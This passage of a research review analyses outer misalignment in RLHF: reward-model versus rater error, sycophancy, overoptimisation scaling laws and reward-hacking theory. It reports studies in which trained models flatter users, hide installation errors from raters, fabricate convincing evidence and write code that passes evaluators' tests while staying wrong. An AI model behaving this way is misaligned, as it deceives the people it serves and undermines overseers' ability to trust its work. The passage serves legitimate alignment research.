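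Lamparth and colleagues also produced the effect in a real training run. A penalty on length shortened a small language model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They suggest this happened because penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models score confident answers higher. They found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough to rule out this kind of substitution.

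### Does the label change the remedy?

For C, the choice of label mostly doesn't change the fix. Someone who calls C an outer failure will want to correct the reward, while someone who calls it the reward model's inner failure will want to train the reward model on more varied data. Both will show C to raters, record that the raters dislike it and fit the reward model again. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 when they collected comparisons throughout the policy's training.

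The label could mislead developers if C never came up in the policy's training. On the second view, the failure is then inner, and the usual remedy is to train the policy in a wider range of situations. But if C comes up in that training while its score is still 9, the policy will learn to give C. The developers therefore have to correct the score, which is supposedly the remedy for outer failures, before they can safely widen the training.

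Collecting more comparisons does not always correct a reward model's mistakes either, because it matters which comparisons are collected. Tien and colleagues could not get a working itch-scratching policy from more data or a larger reward network. Performance improved greatly once they gave the reward model an explicit signal of whether the robot had scratched. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, chose the comparisons that would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. In one of their grid games, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Agents in the data usually stopped at the goal, so a reward model could learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. With the same number of comparisons, their method raised the average return in a version with lava from 8.7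 to 17.7, mainly because fewer reward models learned the wrong goal. There were only five runs per method, and every method did poorly in one of the six games.

The split between rater error and reward-model error is a better guide to what to do next. Fresh comparisons from the same raters will correct C but confirm B's score of 7, however many the developers collect. Developers can easily test which error they have by showing raters a sample of the trained policy's highest-scoring answers. If the raters reject those answers, the reward model needs more data of this kind. If they approve and the designers still object, the raters need better instructions, more information or more time, and the next thing to study is why they approve bad answers.

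Bharadwaj and colleagues applied one remedy to both errors by retraining reward models with added examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, where the reward models had departed from human taste. For lists, where they had matched it, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. If the designers believe people overrate lists, a reward model that disagrees with people more often may be closer to the intended goal.

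Developers can use the reward model to correct an error that arose in the rater. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had a language model compare answers under Anthropic's written constitution, which discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores on a list of named qualities. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, so the AI rater had been favouring sycophancy despite the constitution. The researchers left the rater unchanged and penalised sycophancy in the reward model. Whether the user claimed to like a text then had much less effect on how the trained policies assessed it, including for kinds of text that were not in training. This correction was possible because the researchers already knew which of the rater's preferences they didn't share.

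## When raters approve answers that are wrong or harmful

A reward model that copies its raters exactly will still reward a bad answer that they approve of, such as the well-written answer in the three-answer example, whose mistake the raters missed. Researchers call this kind of failure outer misalignment more readily than any other, but they disagree about which standard the raters have fallen short of.

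### Approval now and informed approval

"What raters approve" can mean what they choose now, with the time and information they have, or what they would choose if they knew everything relevant. Let $h(y)$ be the value raters give an answer now, $h^*(y)$ the value they would give it if fully informed, and $u(y)$ its value by the intended goal. Rater error then splits in two:

$$h(y)-u(y)=\underbrace{\big[h(y)-h^*(y)\big]}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{\big[h^*(y)-u(y)\big]}_{\text{remaining disagreement}}.$$

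Suppose a chatbot praises a business plan that has a fatal flaw. One user hasn't noticed the flaw and likes the praise, but would reject it after learning of the flaw, so the error in this user's rating comes from missing information. Another user knows that the plan is bad and wants the praise anyway. If the designers want honest criticism, more information won't make this user's ratings match that goal.

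On the first view, whether the failure is outer depends on which kind of approval is the objective. Present approval is the wrong objective, so the failure is outer. Informed approval may be a good objective that the ratings measured badly, and it can pass Hubinger's test even though the trained policy is bad. On the second view, all that matters is whether training rewarded the bad answer, so the failure is outer either way. Steiner's argument that human feedback doesn't solve outer alignment is about present approval. Nobody can train on informed approval directly, but researchers can approximate it with an answer key or with experts who have plenty of time, and compare ordinary ratings with that approximation.

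Raters go wrong mainly because they are biased towards answers that agree with the user or sound confident, or because they can't see what the system did. Hiring more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring the wrong answer, the majority prefers it 68% of the time, and with 25 raters it does so 85% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions can push raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree won't remove the bias.

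### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy is the best-studied result of biased approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

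The researchers used 15,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset to test whether raters encourage this. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

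Sharma and colleagues then tested sycophantic answers to 266 misconceptions. Each answer was meant to be persuasive and was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred these answers to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who did not hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

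During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began. However, using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model made the answers less likely to repeat a user's mistakes and shifted them less towards what the user believed. So raters' preferences were only part of the explanation for the sycophancy.

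These preferences are hard to interpret because agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) reports measurements that account for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model graded the answers in three sets of human comparisons on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

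| Dataset | Who judged | Overall gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. These figures are evidence against the idea that raters generally like flattery, but a policy could still learn that agreement is rewarded from cases where the user was right. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is large enough to be a problem by itself.

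### How training amplifies a preference

A weak preference for agreement can have a large effect once a policy is trained on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers. For the KL-penalised objective given earlier, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. The best policy's share of agreeing answers, $p'$, then satisfies

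$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing answers all score one point higher than corrections, the best policy agrees 54% of the time with $\beta=1$ and almost always with $\beta=0.1$. If agreeing answers scored one point lower, the share with $\beta=1$ would fall to 14%. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, training has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. When $\beta$ is small, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones, so the average score doesn't always predict whether sycophancy rises or falls.

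If scores are learned from unlimited comparisons and raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers get a higher average score than corrections exactly when raters' log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, are positive on average. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 0.1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.33. Light optimisation of the resulting scores would reduce sycophancy.

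Shapira and colleagues tested the first step on public reward models, using factual questions in which the user had suggested something false or challenged the answer. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

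They conclude that sycophancy reflects the raters' preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. The evidence for this part is weaker, because their mathematics assumes unlimited data, which largely rules out reward-model error. Their experiment also compared scores with the facts rather than with human votes. The gaps in Bhattacharjee's data are small, so reward models may have exaggerated a mild human preference, as they did with jargon.

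Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. The high Chatbot Arena figure fits this, although the datasets differ in many other ways. As a remedy, the paper derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy at the starting model's level, $\max\big(0,\beta\log(m_1/m_0)\big)$. Applying the penalty requires a way to tell when a user's belief is false, which a mistaken rater lacks.

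AI raters can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values that sound desirable, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony gave higher scores to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, small models trained to satisfy such rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random had mixed effects.

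Some sycophancy depends on what is in a trained model's prompt. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile doesn't change the rewards used in training, so this result alone can't show whether a model learned sycophancy from bad ratings or generalised badly from good ones.

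### When raters cannot see what happened

The standard example of raters being misled by a limited view is a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. The raters couldn't judge depth well from the camera's angle. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. The lines brought the raters' approval closer to what it would have been had they been informed, without changing their idea of a good grasp.

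*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a rater who sees only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever outcome seems better on average under that belief. In one example, an assistant is asked to install a program, and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

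Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. Suppose also that a rater who sees a log with no error messages thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.75 |
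| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. If the rater suspected a hidden failure more than 80% of the time, the assistant would do better to leave its errors visible.

The main theorem covers any such case in which what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value as the rater judges it. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policies that maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$. Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates outcomes and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then

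$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi).$$

RLHF favours a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ over one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. The favoured policy looks better but performs worse, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call it "overjustification" when a policy reduces underestimation at the cost of doing worse. Their example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

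An ideal rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved could work out its average value without looking at any logs, and the gap would vanish. Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic, and ask instead whether training could correct for a rater's limited view if developers knew what the rater believed. In three of four small simulations, this correction produced the best policy where standard RLHF had not. In other cases, the rater's choices don't contain the information needed. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so no number of choices can reveal which behavior the rater would prefer if informed.

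### Does training teach models to mislead raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the problem with human evaluators. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, on 250 questions per task. To represent informed approval, the researchers used answers that people had agreed on without a time limit for the story questions, and full sets of software tests for the programs.

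| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more, on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

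However, the training set-up had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article for the ICLR conference's blog track, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the stories had been cut so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the stories at all. A policy trained this way can only learn to sound correct. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, although their paper doesn't mention the cuts.

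Chandna and colleagues repeated the story task with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original study, it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain models for the other two set-ups. The original study is still good evidence that people are easy to fool when a model has learned only to persuade, because its evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

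### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that incentives to mislead people have affected real products, but through ratings from users rather than paid annotators. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, is a well-documented example of this problem with user ratings. The model began flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

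OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

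The signal OpenAI singles out came from user ratings. The company doesn't identify the primary signal or report that a reward model had wrongly predicted raters' preferences. Some learned model presumably turned past ratings into scores for new answers, so reward-model error may have contributed. But users who tried the update in a small test seemed to like it, so the approval itself was real. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

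OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so the intended goal was clear. If the company's assessment is right, training rewarded sycophancy anyway, and the failure counts as outer misalignment on the second view. The ratings were only partly at fault, since the designers also chose how much weight to give each signal. OpenAI has not published a comparison of training with and without the thumbs data, so how much the data contributed is unknown.

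OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. The change moves the standard towards informed approval, because people often find out later whether advice was good. It doesn't help with users who never find out, or who know and still prefer flattery.

### Overseeing systems smarter than their raters

In each of these cases, adding depth cues, running more tests, or reading GPT-4o's replies more critically could reveal that the raters had approved something bad. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is about cases where nobody can discover this. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, now describes outer alignment as "the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are". The 2020 definition was about whether an objective's best-scoring policy would be good. In the new one, the difficulty is the lack of ground truth: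 even the best-equipped reviewers could not give informed approval, because they would have no reliable way to find out whether an answer is good.

Hubinger thought in November 2025 that developers had not really encountered this problem, because people could still understand what models were doing by reading transcripts of their work. They sometimes needed another model's help, but only because there was so much to read. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed in early 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying researchers were still working "on easy mode".

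Some researchers doubt the problem will be as hard as this suggests. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He also expects each well-aligned model to help people oversee a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but worries that the gap between successive models will grow and that a misaligned model could sabotage research meant to align the next one. Another researcher objected that several measures of capability show steady gains, not widening gaps. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods of AI-assisted oversight had worked better than he expected, but he still thinks much will break down once models are far beyond human ability.

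Another objection is that the definition leaves out most of the failures that have occurred. Raters misjudged the robot hand because they had a bad camera angle, not because it was smarter than they were. GPT-4o's users could have recognised flattery. Under Hubinger's description, these are at most easy versions of the problem, even though training rewarded the wrong behaviour. The description is more useful for explaining why outer alignment may become hard than for classifying a particular failure.

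Stronger models have since replaced the ones Hubinger and Leike were describing, so their remarks don't settle whether the problem had arrived by late 2026. A model can outperform every human expert without causing this problem. For example, when a program can check a proof, people can learn whether the proof is correct even if none of them could have found it. Tasks such as long-term business strategy are harder, because reviewers may be unable to judge a plan even with expert help and plenty of time, and the results come too late to correct the training. Such a failure would also be hard to document, because someone would have to recognise that an answer the reviewers had approved was bad.

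## How much optimisation a learned proxy can bear

Training against a faulty reward model can still improve a policy if it stops in time, as InstructGPT's did. Training for too long causes overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while performance on the intended goal gets worse. Researchers disagree about whether the fault then lies in the proxy alone or also in how hard developers optimised against it.

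### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its score as the true reward (the gold reward) and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against each of these proxies while tracking the gold reward.

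They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. While $d$ is small, the first formula is close to $\alpha d$, so the gold reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Once the $\beta$ term grows faster than $\alpha d$, the gold reward falls.

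If, for illustration, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ in the first formula, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 and returns to zero when it reaches 16. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the gain peaks at about 150 answers per prompt and returns to zero at about 24 million. This KL divergence grows only logarithmically with $n$, whereas in these experiments the KL divergence of reinforcement learning without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation.

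Part of the gap between the proxy's score and the gold reward is harmless. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, selecting for high scores would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high. If the reward and the noise were normally distributed with equal variances, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the proxy's score and would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where a feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality.

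Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that training in $k$ rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward.

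Quality can still decline under too much optimisation when training uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula from reinforcement learning to methods that train the policy directly on pairs of compared responses, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

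### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$, which stands for how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. Someone collects $M$ comparisons without knowing which prompt will come up. The policy can use them, but its KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards must not exceed $K$. Its average gain over $\mu$ then satisfies

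$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound comes from the KL budget. For any quantity $f$, its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Taking $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the chosen answer's reward and $t$ is any positive number, gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

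The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second bound comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and provide no information about the rest, whose expected reward is still $\mu$. The policy can therefore gain no more than the expected advantage of the best relevant answer among those compared. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant, and the highest of $m$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer.

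| Comparisons ($M$) | Cap on the gain, $p=1$ | KL budget beyond which data is the limit, $p=1$ | Cap on the gain, $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 7.1 | 1.26σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 13.3 | 3.58σ |
| 3,000,000 | 5.59σ | 15.6 | 4.17σ |

With $p=1$, increasing the data tenfold from 300,000 comparisons raises the cap by only about 8%. These caps are upper limits rather than forecasts. Comparing every pair among 774 answers takes 299,151 comparisons and identifies the best answer, which on average lies about 3.2σ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues use this construction to show that the formula has the right shape. When $p=1$ and both budgets are large, a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the cap.

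In this model the gain levels off but needn't fall. The proxy used in the proof is each answer's expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy score equals its average gold reward, and raising one raises the other. A fall therefore requires a reward model that estimates gold reward from the comparisons less well than this ideal proxy, for example because it extrapolates too confidently.

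For the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. They applied best-of-$n$ sampling to 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any $n$. A curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. Reweighting the answers by their proxy scores, which imitates KL-penalised training, gave similar results.

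The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt M$ explained only 80% of the variation and a straight line in $M$ only 57%. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm is weaker, because it explained 99.2% and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The square root of the logarithm did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The researchers increased the data by adding prompts and kept the number of comparisons per prompt fixed, so the result may not apply to collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. They also did not train any policies, and only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written.

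Both this experiment and the one from 2022 use a gold model in place of people, so they measure reward-model error and not rater error. Gao and colleagues note that labels can also differ from what people intend, a further source of overoptimisation that their experiment leaves out. If human raters like flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will probably reward it too, and a policy that learns to flatter will appear to improve. Measured against the intended goal, performance could peak earlier than it does on the gold curve, or never rise at all.

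### Can a proxy be safe without a budget?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when developers could optimise a proxy without having to worry about where to stop. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises its score while lowering the true reward. Writing $\tilde J$ for a policy's average proxy reward and $J$ for its average true reward, there must be no two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

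$$\tilde J(\pi)<\tilde J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)>J(\pi').$$

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A reward of one point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't.

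Even this proxy can be hacked if policies can randomise. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and doing nothing else, has an average reward of 0.5 by both measures. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can randomise freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value.

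The argument is simplest when a policy can pick between other policies at random at the start and then stick to its choice. If neither reward is constant and the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both. Any other policy matches one mixture of these two in true reward and one in proxy reward. If the two mixtures have different proportions, a mixture with proportions in between scores higher than that policy on one reward and lower on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. The proportions must therefore always match, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum.

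This condition differs from Hubinger's test, which covers only the best-scoring policies. A proxy can pass that test and still fail within a limited optimisation budget. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3 points, and the proxy gives one point for each. Cleaning all three rooms is the best policy by either measure, so the proxy passes at the optimum. But if a robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom, its proxy reward rises from 1 to 2 while its true value drops from 3 to 2.5. If training stops there, it has done harm.

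Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They concede that their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit, and a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. For proxies that don't meet the definition, they recommend restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation.

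### Guarantees near the starting policy

A reward model can be accurate on average and still give its top score to the worst answer, as in the earlier example of 100 ranked answers. Low error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, relate what a proxy can guarantee to the distance a policy has moved. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation $\rho$ across the starting policy's behaviour. Let $\tilde G$ be a new policy's gain in proxy reward and $G$ its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. Then

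$$G\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved, like KL divergence, but it rises much faster when the policy greatly increases the probability of a rare answer. If $\rho=0.9$ and $\chi^2=1$, a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. If $\rho=0.999$ and the policy always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in a million, $\chi^2$ is about a million, and the formula guarantees a true improvement only if the answer's proxy score is more than about 45 standard deviations above average.

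Laidlaw and colleagues ran a chatbot experiment in which a larger reward model served as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94. They did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

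They also show that limiting each action separately may not be enough for systems that act over many steps. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy gave slightly less insulin each time to save money. Each dose was close to the starting policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in both the situations a policy reached and its actions worked better in that task.

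A KL limit alone may fail even for a chatbot. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider reward models whose errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the starting model's chance of writing an answer that scores above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The chance of a score above one million is then $10^{-18}$. A policy that raises that chance to one in 10,000 gains at least 100 points on average, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.003. If the high scores are errors, the answers are no more useful than before. With a higher threshold, a policy can gain more reward with less divergence, so no KL limit above zero rules such policies out.

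If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of an answer's true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, though they could not search every possible answer. Their theorem also shows that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. They suggest that the fall Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depended on the true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

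### The optimum or a budget?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. They prove that this policy can be safe only if the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about the true reward. The minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and as it becomes less likely that even a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and they think a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of alternatives in case the agent could not achieve the first.

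Whether the minimum is prohibitive depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose safety requires an average true reward of 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal is assigned 0.01, and a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of achieving any given outcome. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that learning one group's value reveals nothing about another's.

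Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. For any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy with that amount and a level of optimisation pressure at which the policy does better on average than the starting point. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

The two kinds of test therefore give very different results. Under the formulas of Gao and colleagues, optimising against any proxy with $\beta$ above zero eventually loses more gold reward than it gained, whether the proxy has 3 million parameters or 3 billion, so all such proxies fail at the optimum. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, each of these proxies with positive $\alpha$ also has a range of budgets within which optimising against it improves on the starting policy.

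The case for testing at the optimum is that optimisation budgets are hard to set and easy to exceed. Developers training on human preferences have no gold curve from which to find the peak. A KL limit chosen for one method may be wrong for another, and someone can add best-of-$n$ sampling after release. Skalse and colleagues also cite cases in which the true reward rose for a long time and then suddenly collapsed. Hubinger's worry about stronger optimisers also supports testing at the optimum.

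The case for a budget is that developers don't train to the optimum, and a test that almost every learned proxy fails can't help them choose between proxies. The budget test is better for explaining a failure in an existing system, provided the verdict includes the optimisation method and how far it went. Outer misalignment is then a property of the proxy and the training run together. In the best-of-$n$ example above, the same scores are safe to use with 150 answers per prompt and harmful with 100 million.

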